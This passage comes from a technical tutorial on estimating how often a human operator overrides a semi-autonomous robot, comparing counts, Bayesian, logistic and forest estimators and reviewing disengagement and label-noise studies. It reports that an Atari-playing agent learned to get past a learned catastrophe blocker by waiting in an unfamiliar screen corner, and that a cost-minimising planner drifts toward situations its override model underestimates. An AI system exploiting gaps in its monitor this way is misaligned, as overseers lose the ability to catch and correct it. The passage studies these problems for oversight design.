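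The trees differ because each one typically learns from its own random sample of the log, and because each considers only a random subset of the features at each step. The sample is drawn with replacement, so some crossings appear twice and others not at all. The forest averages the trees' estimates.

The campus log is small enough to work out what a forest would predict for a crossing in heavy traffic with a poor view. Suppose each tree considers one randomly chosen feature at each split, a common default when there are only two features. About half the trees split on view first and put the crossing in the poor-view group, where half the crossings ended in an override. The other half split on traffic first and put it in the heavy-traffic group, which has no overrides. The forest averages these predictions to about 0.25, so its estimate depends on how often each feature is chosen first.

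In the situations the robot has tried, fully grown trees nearly reproduce the raw counts. The forest's estimate for heavy traffic with a clear view is therefore almost zero, which the planner again treats as certainty. Requiring a minimum number of crossings in each group would make the estimate less extreme, but it would also mix different situations in the same group.

Some software packages also combine the trees by counting votes instead of averaging shares, with each tree voting for the more common response in its group. In light traffic with a clear view, where the operator overrode one crossing in 20, almost every tree would vote for "no response", and the estimated override rate would fall from 0.05 to about zero. The difference matters for a planner that multiplies the probability by a penalty of 30, though not for someone who only wants to know the most likely response.

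The forests worked well in simulation. On a fixed route, the car's costs fell markedly after fewer than 40 feedback signals. In the problem with the parked truck, the car took just over 100 signals to learn to choose the right level of autonomy in every situation it could reach.

The simulated operators made this fairly easy because, apart from a fixed share of random responses, they followed short lists of conditions. For example, they objected to a right turn only if there was a pedestrian, a blocked view and at least one other vehicle. Decision trees are good at learning rules of this form. Real people's responses may change more gradually with the number of cars or the density of the fog, and a smooth function would probably need fewer examples than a tree to capture that.

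### Learning from real disengagements

Researchers have trained larger classifiers on human takeovers of real robots and cars, usually called disengagements. *LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020) used disengagements to teach a small four-wheeled robot to drive along sidewalks. A person walked behind the robot with a remote control and took over when it hit an obstacle, drove into the street or turned into a driveway, or was about to do so.

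The dataset covered 17.4 km of sidewalk and took six hours to collect. The robot saved a record every half metre, for a total of 34,800 records with 1,926 disengagements. A neural network received the current camera image and a sequence of planned steering commands, and predicted the probability of a disengagement at each step of the plan. The robot compared many possible plans, took the first step of the one whose probabilities had the lowest sum, and then planned again.

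On 2.3 km of unfamiliar sidewalk, the robot travelled an average of 87.5 m between disengagements. A network trained to imitate steering on the same data, excluding the two metres around each disengagement, averaged 13.4 m. A reinforcement-learning method averaged 2.0 m, although the researchers had to rebuild it because its code was unavailable. In another test, further training on data from a 1.3 km stretch raised the average distance there from 101 m to 218 m.

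These results show that disengagements contain enough information to steer a robot, but not that the predicted probabilities were accurate. The test route had no junctions, so the planner only had to rank possible paths, and it could do that well even if every probability were several times too high. A competence-aware robot also compares the expected cost of an override with the fixed cost of manual control, so it needs accurate probabilities as well as a correct ranking.

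The people in this study also followed a simple rule of taking over for three specified kinds of failure, so the network could learn what a failure looks like. An operator who takes over because a cyclist is waiting behind the robot gives the same signal, but the reason does not appear in the front camera's images.

A second group of studies used BMW test cars. *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*, a doctoral thesis (Kuhn, 2022), describes classifiers that learned to predict disengagements up to seven seconds ahead. One used the car's recent motion, such as its speed, steering angle and acceleration. Another used the car's planned paths, and a third used sequences of camera images.

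| Input | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Motion of the car | 78.8% |
| Planned paths | 79.6% |
| Camera images | 85.1% |
| All three combined | 89.1% |

Images were the best single source, probably because a crowded intersection is visible well before the car reacts to it. *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* (2022), a journal article from the same project, reports that the image model learned to recognise generally difficult places, while the motion model detected the sudden braking or swerving just before a failure. The article combined the two models by averaging their probabilities. Its dataset contained 14 hours of autonomous driving, while *Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* used more than 2,600 disengagements from over six months of test drives.

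Seven seconds' warning would be valuable for a robot that cannot easily turn back once it has left the kerb. But these labels are not suitable for a competence model as they stand, because they include disengagements by the car's automatic safety systems as well as by people. A classifier trained on both partly learns to predict the automatic disengagements.

The share of disengagements started by people varies a good deal between datasets. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) reviews studies of the reports that companies must file when they test automated cars in California. People started about half of the disengagements in a Waymo sample from 2014 to 2016, but only 25% of those in a later and broader study. The other 75% may not be direct evidence of what an operator finds acceptable. Designers can separate the two kinds afterwards only if the log records whether a person or the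 system ended each run.

Even takeovers by people can be evidence of different things, so *DRARL* (2025), a method for improving a driving controller, first tries to establish why each disengagement occurred. It generates 1,000 possible futures for each nearby road user and checks whether the road user's actual behavior was very improbable. In one case, a pedestrian who had seemed about to yield sped up instead. The method correctly identified 92.5% of 2,400 frames from casual disengagements and 94.7% of 600 frames from disengagements that the controller had not caused.

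Sorting takeovers by cause greatly reduced the controller's collisions in two simulated scenarios. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it collided in 45% and 42% of runs. Training it on the identified causes lowered those rates to 0% and 6%, while training it on randomly assigned causes gave 12% and 35%. A competence model should still keep the casual takeovers, but it could use the same sorting to fill in the reason when the operator leaves it blank.

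*DRARL* also reflects a broader change in how researchers use takeovers. The fleet system of Yu and colleagues and the preference method of Cai and colleagues, both described earlier, use people's corrections to train the controller itself. This can make the robot better at crossing streets, but it doesn't give the planner a probability that the operator will object. A robot trained this way still needs a feedback profile, which may need new data each time the controller changes.

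### Classifiers that stand in for the operator

A classifier can also take over some of the operator's work. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried this in *Trial without Error* with software learning to play Atari games. For about four and a half hours, one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game and blocked any action that would have led to what the team had defined as a catastrophe. A neural network then learned to imitate these decisions and did the blocking for the rest of the training.

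In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen. The network learned this from 120 blocked actions and let no catastrophic actions through afterwards, even when connected to a player that had been rewarded for going there. It also let none through in Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where the character could die in more varied ways, it reduced deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame but did not eliminate them.

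In Road Runner, a player can score more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level. An earlier version of the Road Runner network blocked the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the player learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen to be caught, which looked unlike anything in the network's training data. The death rate rose almost to the level without any blocking. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames, and the death rate with the retrained network was 20 times lower.

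Similarly, a competence-aware planner minimizes expected cost, so it tends to choose situations where its feedback profile underestimates the chance of an override. For example, the logistic regression predicts a near-zero chance of an override in heavy traffic with a poor view, which could lead the planner to cross there. While someone is supervising, overrides will correct the error after a few crossings, but nothing will correct it if the robot already has permission to cross alone in those conditions.

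Saunders and colleagues also worked out how much supervision such a network needs:

$$\text{time} = \text{time per observation} \times \frac{\text{observations}}{\text{blocked actions}} \times \text{blocked actions needed}$$

In Pong, each observation took 0.8 seconds and one in 166 was a catastrophe, so collecting 120 examples of catastrophes took a little over four hours. Once the player had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, only about one observation in 100,000 was a catastrophe, and collecting 120 would have taken about 110 days. A delivery robot has the same problem, because overrides become rarer as it improves. At its present rate of three overrides in 29 crossings, the campus robot would need about 1,160 supervised crossings to collect 120 overrides, and more if it improved in the meantime.

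A learned model of the environment may reduce how much data is needed. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019) trained two kinds of blocker on 500 to 2,000 steps of human oversight. The one with an environment model was on average 20% more accurate than the one without, and at three of the four training sizes it missed no action that the person would have blocked. This result is weaker if the test included few such actions. If there were only 20, for example, a blocker that misses about one in eight on average could still catch them all.

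Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, used takeovers in a different way, to set a limit on how unsure a controller may be. They trained several neural networks to drive a car around stationary vehicles, and measured how much the networks disagreed about what to do:

$$d(o) = \big\lVert \operatorname{diag}(C) \big\rVert_2$$

Here $o$ is what the car observes and $C$ is the covariance matrix of the networks' outputs. The result, which the paper calls doubt, is large where the networks have seen little data. The software recorded the doubt each time the human driver took over. The threshold was the average of the last quarter of these values, because the later takeovers came from controllers most like the final one.

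In simulation, the threshold separated safer from more dangerous starting positions, even though all were within eight metres of an obstacle. Cars that started below the threshold collided 0.6 times per kilometre and left the road 0.6 times per kilometre, compared with 7.5 and 12.1 times for cars that started above it.

The threshold has two weaknesses as a model of what operators accept. First, it is the average doubt at takeovers, so unless the values are heavily skewed, a large share of takeovers happened below it. A robot that treated everything below the threshold as acceptable would wrongly include those moments. Second, the calculation ignores doubt at moments when the driver let the car continue. If doubt was just as high then, the threshold would be a poor guide to what the driver accepts. A classifier trained on both kinds of moment, with doubt as one of its features, would show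 whether doubt predicts takeovers.

### Rare overrides

Overrides made up 5.5% of the records in the sidewalk dataset. A classifier that always predicted "no disengagement" would be right 94.5% of the time but useless, because it would miss every override. The same prediction would be right for 26 of the campus robot's 29 crossings.

Basich and colleagues avoided this trap by using the Matthews correlation coefficient when they tested whether a new feature improved the feedback profile. For a choice between override and no response, it is:

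$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

$TP$ and $TN$ are the numbers of correctly predicted overrides and non-overrides, $FP$ is the number of false alarms, and $FN$ is the number of missed overrides. Perfect prediction scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0. A classifier that always gives the same answer also scores 0, by convention. In the 2022 experiments, a new feature had to raise the score by at least 0.2. In the 2021 version, a new feature had to raise the score by 0.05 and bring it above 0.5.

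The coefficient only measures yes-or-no predictions. A profile that puts the chance of an override at 0.05 and one that puts it at 0.45 both predict "no override", so they get the same score. With a penalty of 30, the cost of supervision would be 2.5 under the first profile and 14.5 under the second, and supervision would be preferable to manual control only under the first. Designers therefore also have to test the probabilities.

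A classifier can also detect most disengagements and still give mostly false warnings. Kuhn's combined classifier predicted over 86% of disengagements seven seconds ahead, with false alarms in less than 15% of the sequences that ended without one. How often a warning is correct depends on how common disengagements are. At these rates, about 39% of warnings would be correct if one sequence in ten led to a disengagement, but only about 5% if one in 100 did. In the second case, a robot that handed over control at every warning would interrupt its operator about 18 times for each disengagement it correctly predicted.

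Developers often give rare overrides more weight when training a classifier. Kahn and colleagues filled half of each training batch with sequences that ended in a disengagement. Saunders and colleagues gave blocked and permitted actions equal total weight in two of their games. They also set a low threshold for blocking, because a missed catastrophe was much worse than a false alarm.

Both methods distort the probabilities. Suppose the campus robot's designers give its three overrides the same total weight as its 26 clean runs, so that each override counts 8.7 times. In light traffic with a clear view, a model that fits each row exactly would then estimate the override rate at 0.31 instead of 0.05. With a penalty of 30, the higher estimate is just enough to make the robot hand over control at the crossings it has handled best.

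The distortion is easy to undo if the designers know the weight $w$ that each override received. They convert the model's probability $\tilde p$ into odds and divide by $w$:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{1}{w} \cdot \frac{\tilde p}{1-\tilde p}$$

Here the odds of 0.456 become 0.053, and the probability returns to 0.05. The correction is only approximate for a model with a penalty or a neural network that stopped training early. Recalibration is a more general method. It fits a logistic regression to fresh crossings in their natural proportions, with the log-odds of the classifier's prediction as the only input. This regression has two coefficients, but fitting it still requires more than a few overrides.

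Copying overrides can also make a classifier look more accurate than it is. If developers copy them before dividing the data into training and test sets, the same override can land in both, and the classifier is then tested on examples it has memorised. The same happens if neighbouring frames from one crossing are split between the two sets. It is safer to divide the log by whole crossings, or by whole afternoons if the operator's mood matters, and then copy overrides only within the training set.

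The campus robot has only three distinct overrides to learn from, even if the designers copy them many times. Weighting can change the classifier's penalty for missing an override, but it adds no information about what other overrides would look like.

### Choosing an estimator

The three approaches give these override rates for the campus robot. The Bayesian column uses the uniform prior, and the override rate has a 95% chance of being below the figure in brackets. The logistic regression has a penalty of 1, and the forest averages the shares in its trees.

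| Traffic | View | Overrides / crossings | Count | Bayesian | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Clear | 1 / 20 | 0.05 | 0.09 (0.21) | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Light | Poor | 2 / 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 (0.81) | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| Heavy | Clear | 0 / 5 | 0 | 0.14 (0.39) | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Heavy | Poor | 0 / 0 | Undefined | 0.50 (0.95) | 0.17 | 0.25 |

With a penalty of 30 for an override, all four estimates favour supervision when the view is clear, but they differ when it is poor. In light traffic with a poor view, the logistic regression favours supervision, although the operator has stopped half of the crossings, and the other three favour manual control. In heavy traffic with a poor view, both classifiers favour supervision, the Bayesian estimate favours manual control, and the count provides no basis for choosing.

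The choice of estimator depends mostly on how much data the robot has in each situation. With dozens of crossings, the methods roughly agree and a count is enough, though a Bayesian estimate takes hardly any more work and avoids the false certainty of a zero probability. With fewer than about ten crossings, the prior or penalty strongly influences the result, so designers should try several and see whether the robot's choice of level changes.

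The choice of estimator also depends on the number of features. A robot with two or three yes-or-no features can keep a separate Beta distribution for each situation. With ten features, most situations will have no data, so a penalised logistic regression is a sensible first choice. Pairwise terms can be added once there are enough overrides to support them. Forests work well when operators follow rules with sharp conditions. Camera images call for a neural network and far more data. At its present override rate, the campus robot would need about 18,600 supervised crossings to collect as many overrides as the sidewalk robot's 1,926 disengagements.

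Some decisions need a measure of uncertainty as well as an estimate. If the designers want to be 95% confident that the override rate is below 0.15 before the robot asks to cross alone, a single probability from a classifier isn't enough. The logistic regression estimates a rate of 0.07 for heavy traffic with a clear view, but the robot has crossed in those conditions only five times. Disagreement between the trees of a forest is a poor measure of this uncertainty, because in the campus log the standard deviation between trees is about 0.3 both for the situation with four crossings and for the one with none.

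Designers can combine the two approaches by using a classifier to set the prior. For heavy traffic with a poor view, they could take the logistic regression's 0.17 and give it the weight of two crossings, which makes the prior Beta(0.35, 1.65). If the operator overrides the first two crossings, the estimate rises to 0.59. If both are clean runs, it falls to 0.09. If a situation already has data, the designers should leave its crossings out when they fit the classifier, or they will count them twice.

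Counts are the easiest to audit, but a small logistic regression is also fairly easy. In the version above, a poor view multiplies the odds of an override by 3.0 and heavy traffic multiplies them by 0.72. A safety officer would notice the 0.72 and ask why the model predicts fewer overrides in heavier traffic. The same mistake is harder to find in a forest of 100 trees, and harder still in a neural network that takes camera images as input.

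Published comparisons only partly show how to choose an estimator. Rabiee and colleagues' learned predictor outperformed counts in unfamiliar places, Korkmaz and Bıyık's probit model outperformed a neural network, and in Kuhn's thesis changing the input made a clear difference. These results suggest looking first at what information the estimator receives, and how much.

For the campus robot, with 29 crossings and two features, the Bayesian estimates are the best choice. They stay at 0.5 for heavy traffic with a poor view, and the designers can learn more about that case by having the robot ask for approval there. If the operator refuses half of the requests, drives the robot across after each refusal, and lets the approved crossings run, the average cost of asking is $2 + 0.5 \times (3 + 10) = 8.5$, compared with 10 for manual control. Each answer also adds a label to the only row of the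 log that has none.

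## When one operator's responses are inconsistent

The operator has stopped two of the campus robot's four crossings in light traffic with a poor view. At least three causes could produce this record. The operator may have a settled opinion of such crossings but sometimes slip, for example by braking out of nervousness or looking away at the wrong moment. They may be responding consistently to something the robot doesn't record, such as ice on the road. Or the crossings may be borderline, so that the operator could either allow or stop the same one.

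An operator's responses may be inconsistent because of slips, a feature missing from the robot's model, or a borderline case. These look the same in the log, but designers should respond to each differently. Slips slow the robot's learning without changing what the operator wants. When a feature is missing, the robot treats two different situations as the same. In a borderline case, the operator has no settled opinion for the robot to learn, so the robot has to plan for unpredictable responses.

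### What consistency means

Basich and colleagues use ε to describe how consistently an operator responds, but they define it differently across papers. In *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, ε is an upper limit on the chance that an operator answers two identical queries differently. In their other 2020 paper, the operator gives the same response with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. In the 2022 journal article, the operator gives the settled response with probability at least ε. A reliable operator therefore has an ε near 0 in the 2020 papers and near 1 in the 2022 article.

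The simulations in the journal article use a slightly different quantity, here called the consistency, $c$, which is the share of the time that the operator follows their own rules. The rest of the time, they choose at random from the signals possible at that level of autonomy. With two possible signals, a random one matches the settled response half the time, so an operator with a consistency of 0.8 gives the settled response 90% of the time. The experiments in the 2020 paper that treats ε as noise used 5% random feedback, which is a consistency of 0.95.

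Basich and colleagues tested how an operator's consistency affects learning in their simulated car in Amherst, using a random start and destination for each trip. The operators had fixed consistencies of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. With all three, the car learned the best level of autonomy in every state it could reach, but it needed roughly twice as many feedback signals with the 0.8 operator.

The test was easy in one respect, because the best level was always either manual control or unsupervised driving. Even with the least consistent operator, the car only had to distinguish an override rate of 0.1 from one of 0.9. The operator's slips were also independent of each other, though in practice they may not be.

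### What slips do to a limit on the override rate

Slips cause more trouble when a robot has to bring its override rate below a fixed limit before it gets more autonomy. If the operator accepts every crossing in a situation, all the overrides there are slips, and their rate is:

$$P(\text{override} \mid \text{accepts}) = \frac{1-c}{2}$$

In the simulations, the car was allowed to drive unsupervised only where the likelihood of an override was below 0.15, or below 0.05 in the problem with the parked truck.

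| Consistency | Override rate if the operator accepts | Override rate if the operator objects | Can meet a limit of 0.15 | Can meet a limit of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.95 | Yes | No |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.90 | Yes | No |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.85 | No | No |

An operator with a consistency of 0.8 overrides 10% of the crossings they are happy with, so the robot's true override rate cannot fall below a limit of 0.05, however well it drives. In general, the rate can fall below a limit only if the operator's consistency exceeds 1 minus twice that limit.

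More data makes the problem worse. With this operator, a robot's chance of passing the test by having a raw override rate below 0.05 would fall from 59% after five crossings to 12% after 20 and 2% after 100.

Even when the robot can meet a limit, doing so may take a long time. Under the uniform prior, 18 crossings without an override were enough for 95% confidence that the override rate was below 0.15. With an operator who slips 10% of the time, the robot would typically need about 150 crossings, including 15 overrides, for the same confidence. This may also help explain why the simulated car needed more signals with the 0.8 operator. If the simulation applied its limit of 0.15 to the car's estimates, a car using raw counts would have missed the limit after ten acceptable manoeuvres 26% of the time at a consistency of 0.8, 9% of the time at 0.9, and never at 1.0.

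Designers who know the consistency can correct for it. If the operator really objects to a share $g$ of the crossings, the override rate is $r = (1-c)/2 + cg$, which gives:

$$g = \frac{r - (1-c)/2}{c}$$

With $c = 0.8$, an override rate of 0.14 corresponds to real objections to 5% of crossings. The designers could therefore raise the limit from 0.05 to 0.14 without accepting more objections. But if the operator's consistency is really 0.95, the same override rate means real objections to 12% of crossings. The designers would then be dismissing as slips many overrides that the operator had good reason to make.

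The planner should go on using the uncorrected rate, because slips cost the operator effort too.

### Telling the causes apart

If an operator's consistency is 0.8, slips alone produce an override rate near 0.1 or 0.9, depending on their settled response. A rate that stays near 0.5 must have another cause, either a missing feature or a borderline case.

The software that Basich and colleagues use to find missing features includes a check of this kind. It looks for situations where the recorded responses would be improbable if one signal were correct and the operator gave it with at least the assumed probability. For two overrides in four crossings, when each response is settled with probability 0.9, the chance is:

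$$\binom{4}{2} \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1^2 = 0.049$$

This hints that the two overrides with a poor view are more than slips. Five overrides in ten crossings would have a probability of only 0.0015. It is safer to sum the probabilities of all results at least as mixed as the recorded one, because any exact count becomes improbable in a large log. Even the most likely number of slips in 1,000 crossings has a probability below 5%.

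The earlier example of push and pull doors shows the pattern. The robot asked about 50 doors, and the operator refused the 15 that had to be pulled. An operator who approved of opening every door but slipped 10% of the time would refuse about five, and the chance of 15 or more refusals would be roughly 1 in 14,000. The robot's designers can fix the inconsistency by adding door type to the features it uses. Without that feature, the robot still settles on the best level for the doors as it represents them, but Basich and colleagues note that this level may be low.

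However, a low override rate does not rule out a missing feature. Suppose an operator never slips but sees black ice at one crossing in ten and stops the robot each time. The override rate is 0.1, the same as for an operator with a consistency of 0.8 who had no objections.

Asking about the same crossing twice can separate these cases. The designers could show the operator recordings of past crossings, mix in repeats, and count how often the two answers to one recording differ:

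| Cause | Share of crossings the operator objects to | Share of repeated pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Slips only, consistency 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Hidden hazard in one crossing in ten, no slips | 0.10 | 0 |
| Hidden feature in half the crossings, no slips | 0.50 | 0 |
| Borderline case | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The method has limits. The recording may not show the ice, and an operator at a desk may judge a crossing more calmly than one with a hand near the brake. The operator also has to forget the first answer before giving the second.

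*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) uses repeated judgements in this way to study people who label text. Its model separates errors due to ambiguous items, an annotator's stable habits, and passing lapses such as fatigue. The model was applied to 500 pairs of sentences, for which four people judged whether the second sentence followed from the first. The same people returned two months later to judge the pooled labels and explanations, without knowing whose they were.

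The error rate, measured against the consensus, varied more between items (standard deviation 0.74 on the log-odds scale) than between people (0.30) or between the two rounds (0.22). The odds of an error were about nine times as high on ambiguous items, but this result is partly circular because the researchers used the pattern of the labels to identify those items. Still, the study gives designers a reason to look for difficult situations before they blame a careless operator.

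When a situation is borderline, more data and more features won't help much. The designers could agree a rule with the operator, such as never crossing when a parked van hides the kerb, which might settle it. Otherwise, the planner should treat 0.5 as the true rate, and so favour supervision when the override penalty is 10 and manual control when it is 30.

### Estimating consistency without knowing the right answers

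The corrections above require a value for $c$, which the log of supervised crossings doesn't directly provide. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), a study of how people check the outputs of AI models, states that one noisy label per item is generally not enough to work out the true accuracy when the human's reliability is unknown. Estimating it requires repeated labels, a trusted second judgement or further assumptions.

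Repeated labels are enough if slips are equally likely in both directions. Two answers to the same recording differ when exactly one of them is the settled response, so the share of differing pairs, $D$, depends only on the consistency:

$$D = 2 \times \frac{1+c}{2} \times \frac{1-c}{2} = \frac{1-c^2}{2}, \qquad c = \sqrt{1-2D}$$

The designers can estimate the operator's consistency, $c$, without knowing which answers were right or how many of the crossings the operator finds acceptable. If nine of 50 pairs differ, $D = 0.18$ and $c = 0.8$. But the exact 95% interval for $D$ runs from 0.086 to 0.314, so $c$ could be anywhere between 0.61 and 0.91. Fifty pairs would therefore be too few to tell whether a limit of 0.05 is attainable. Borderline recordings also produce differing pairs, which makes the operator look less consistent than they are.

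The designers can instead mix in cases whose answers they already know. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), which looks for wrong labels in image test sets, used 30 such control items to measure a volunteer annotator's error rates. The annotator decided 29 of them and was right on 86% of those. The annotator never called a correct label wrong, but accepted 29% of the wrong labels. This rate is very uncertain because only 14 of the decided controls had wrong labels, and the exact interval runs from 8% to 58%.

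If a robot's operator made errors like these, it would be misleading to assume that slips are uniformly random. The operator would never stop a crossing that they accepted, so the robot could meet a limit of 0.05 after all. But they would also let through 29% of the crossings they should have stopped, so the override rate would understate their objections. One-sided errors seem likely under supervision because overriding the robot takes effort, while missing a problem takes none. For a robot, the control items could be recordings of crossings that ended in a near miss, mixed with plainly safe ones.

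Some methods need no control items if several people judge the same cases. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) recovers each person's error rates by assuming that the people are mostly accurate and mostly agree. A robot with one operator has to rely on repeated responses from that person.

### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

Dawid and Skene (1979) published the standard algorithm for estimating error rates and true answers together. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) explains how it works when many annotators label the same items, with a table of error rates for each annotator. The same calculation works for one operator who has responded several times in each situation.

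It starts from a guess about which situations the operator objects to. It then alternates between estimating the error rates from that guess and improving the guess with those error rates. For two signals there are three unknowns:

- $d$, the share of situations to which the operator objects
- $h$, the chance of an override when the operator objects
- $f$, the chance of an override when the operator accepts

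Let $q_i$ be the current probability that the operator objects to situation $i$, where they have made $k_i$ overrides in $n_i$ crossings. The first step averages $q_i$ to get $d$, and computes the two override rates with each crossing weighted by $q_i$ or $1-q_i$:

$$h = \frac{\sum_i q_i k_i}{\sum_i q_i n_i}, \qquad f = \frac{\sum_i (1-q_i) k_i}{\sum_i (1-q_i) n_i}$$

The next step applies Bayes' rule to each situation:

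$$q_i = \frac{d\,h^{k_i}(1-h)^{n_i-k_i}}{d\,h^{k_i}(1-h)^{n_i-k_i} + (1-d)\,f^{k_i}(1-f)^{n_i-k_i}}$$

Suppose a robot has made five supervised crossings in each of four situations, and the operator stopped 0, 1, 1 and 4 of them. The usual starting guess is the share of overrides, so the $q_i$ are 0, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8. Their average is $d = 0.3$, and the override rates are:

$$h = \frac{0.2 + 0.2 + 3.2}{5 \times 1.2} = 0.60, \qquad f = \frac{0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8}{5 \times 2.8} = 0.17$$

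With these values, Bayes' rule raises the probability of an objection in the last situation from 0.8 to 0.97, and lowers it in the two middle ones from 0.2 to 0.08. Repeating the steps changes the numbers less and less:

| Round | $d$ | $h$ | $f$ | $q$ with no overrides | $q$ with one override | $q$ with four overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.97 |
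| 2 | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Final | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Without being given any correct answers, the algorithm infers that the operator objects only to the last situation. It treats the one override in each of the middle two situations as a slip, and the one run without an override in the last as a miss. It also estimates that the operator overrides 14% of the crossings they find acceptable and lets through 21% of those they object to.

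Without further assumptions, this needs at least three responses per situation. Two responses can contain zero, one or two overrides, and the frequencies of these outcomes give only two independent numbers for three unknowns. A simpler version, which Ibrahim and colleagues call the one-coin model, assumes that both kinds of error are equally common. Its single reliability figure is the $C$ of policy shaping, estimated from the data instead of assumed.

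The algorithm is only guaranteed to reach a local optimum, so the result can depend on the starting guess. If it started with the labels reversed, it would find an equally good solution with "object" and "accept" swapped.

Like policy shaping, it assumes that every situation has one true answer, so a missing feature can make its estimates wrong. With the final estimates above, two overrides in four crossings give a 40% probability of an objection, but 20 in 40 give 99.7%, even though the operator let half the crossings pass in both cases. Designers should check for stable rates near 0.5 before they run it. Some extended versions let error rates vary with the difficulty of each item, but they have more unknowns to estimate.

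### When one objection is enough

In *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018) used the algorithm for situations in which a missing feature was the main source of noise. Their example is a self-driving car trained in a simulator without emergency vehicles. The car can't distinguish a street with an ambulance from one without, so it keeps driving when it should pull over. In their definition, a state is a blind spot if the learned action is unacceptable in at least one real situation that looks the same to the machine.

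Under this definition, one unacceptable label outweighs any number of acceptable ones, because it proves that a bad version of the state exists. Even a hundred acceptable labels don't rule that out, since they may all come from streets without an ambulance. In the notation above, $f$ is zero, so one objection raises $q$ to 1, while acceptable labels lower it only gradually. If a blind spot produces an objection 30% of the time, ten acceptable labels in a row multiply the odds of a blind spot by $0.7^{10}$, or about 0.028.

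The rule depends on the operator never objecting by mistake. An operator with a consistency of 0.8 would have an 88% chance of stopping at least one of 20 acceptable crossings, and the robot would soon treat most streets as blind spots. Ramakrishnan and colleagues could use the rule safely because their operators were computer programs that knew the value of every action.

The study distinguishes two kinds of label noise. State representation noise arises because the machine attaches labels from different real situations to what it sees as one state. Action mismatch noise arises when the machine only watches the operator act and treats every difference from its own plan as an objection, although both actions may be acceptable. All five types of feedback in the study had the first kind, and two also had the second:

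| Feedback | How the machine gets a label | Action mismatch noise |
|---|---|---|
| Random states, direct | The operator judges its action in a randomly chosen state | No |
| Random states, observed | It compares its action with the operator's in such a state | Yes |
| Demonstrations, reviewed | The operator does the task, then judges each action on which the two differ | No |
| Demonstrations, observed | The operator does the task, and every difference counts as an objection | Yes |
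| Corrections | The operator watches it do the task and stops unacceptable actions | No |

Corrections are most like the overrides an operator makes while supervising the robot, where silence counts as acceptance. Corrections and demonstrations are also biased because they cover only the states that come up while someone does the task.

The method first combines the labels for each state with the Dawid–Skene algorithm, fixing $f$ at zero when there is no action mismatch noise. It then trains a random forest to predict blind spots in states without labels, giving more weight to states whose combined label is more certain. This can work only if blind spots are related to features the machine records, as emergency vehicles might be to size or colour. Because blind spots are rare, the researchers duplicated the blind-spot examples until the classes were balanced. They held out 30% of the data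 to choose a threshold at which the predicted share of blind spots matched their share in the training data. The threshold corrects the number of states flagged, but doesn't ensure that the forest's probabilities are accurate.

They tested the method on two games. In Catcher, a paddle learns to move under falling fruit. In the changed version, some fruit on the right is bad, and the player loses 100 points for being directly under it but can't see which fruit is bad. A strict operator accepted only the best action, and a lenient one objected only to the worst mistakes. The table shows how well the forest identified blind spots in states that had not appeared in the feedback. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect.

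| Feedback in Catcher | F1, strict operator | F1, lenient operator |
|---|---|---|
| Random states, direct | 0.994 | 0.700 |
| Random states, observed | 0.993 | 0.833 |
| Demonstrations, reviewed | 0.453 | 0.152 |
| Demonstrations, observed | 0.477 | 0.274 |
| Corrections | 0.461 | 0.520 |

With randomly chosen states, the Dawid–Skene step did much better than a majority vote, which mostly predicted "safe" because acceptable labels were far more common. On observed demonstrations by the lenient operator, it only equalled the vote. The choice of states mattered more than the noise in the labels. Someone who plays well avoids bad fruit, so their demonstrations contain little information about the states where the machine gets into trouble, while a lenient operator's corrections come from those states.

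The other game was FlappyBird, in which a bird flies between pipes. In the changed version, some pipes are copper and the bird should approach them low. Flying high there costs 100 points, and the player can't see what a pipe is made of. The researchers let the player ask the operator for the best action whenever the forest predicted a blind spot:

| Feedback in FlappyBird | Reward, strict operator | Share of steps with a question | Reward, lenient operator | Share of steps with a question |
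|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask | 12.69 | 100% | 12.66 | 100% |
| Never ask | −318.77 | 0% | −316.17 | 0% |
| Demonstrations, reviewed | −151.15 | 25% | −373.46 | 5% |
| Demonstrations, observed | −197.84 | 20% | −186.46 | 23% |
| Corrections | −147.21 | 21% | −125.44 | 14% |

With a lenient operator, corrections closed 58% of the gap between never asking and always asking, with questions at only 14% of the steps. The reward was still heavily negative, so the forest was missing many dangerous states. Ramakrishnan and colleagues note that a lower threshold would prevent more of these errors but require more questions.

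When the operator was lenient, a player that learned from reviewed demonstrations did worse than one that never asked, even though the reviewed demonstrations had cleaner labels than the observed ones. The review marked the early part of each approach as safe, so the player didn't ask there and flew high, into states that no demonstration had covered. The noisier labels from observed demonstrations made the player ask more often, which happened to protect it.

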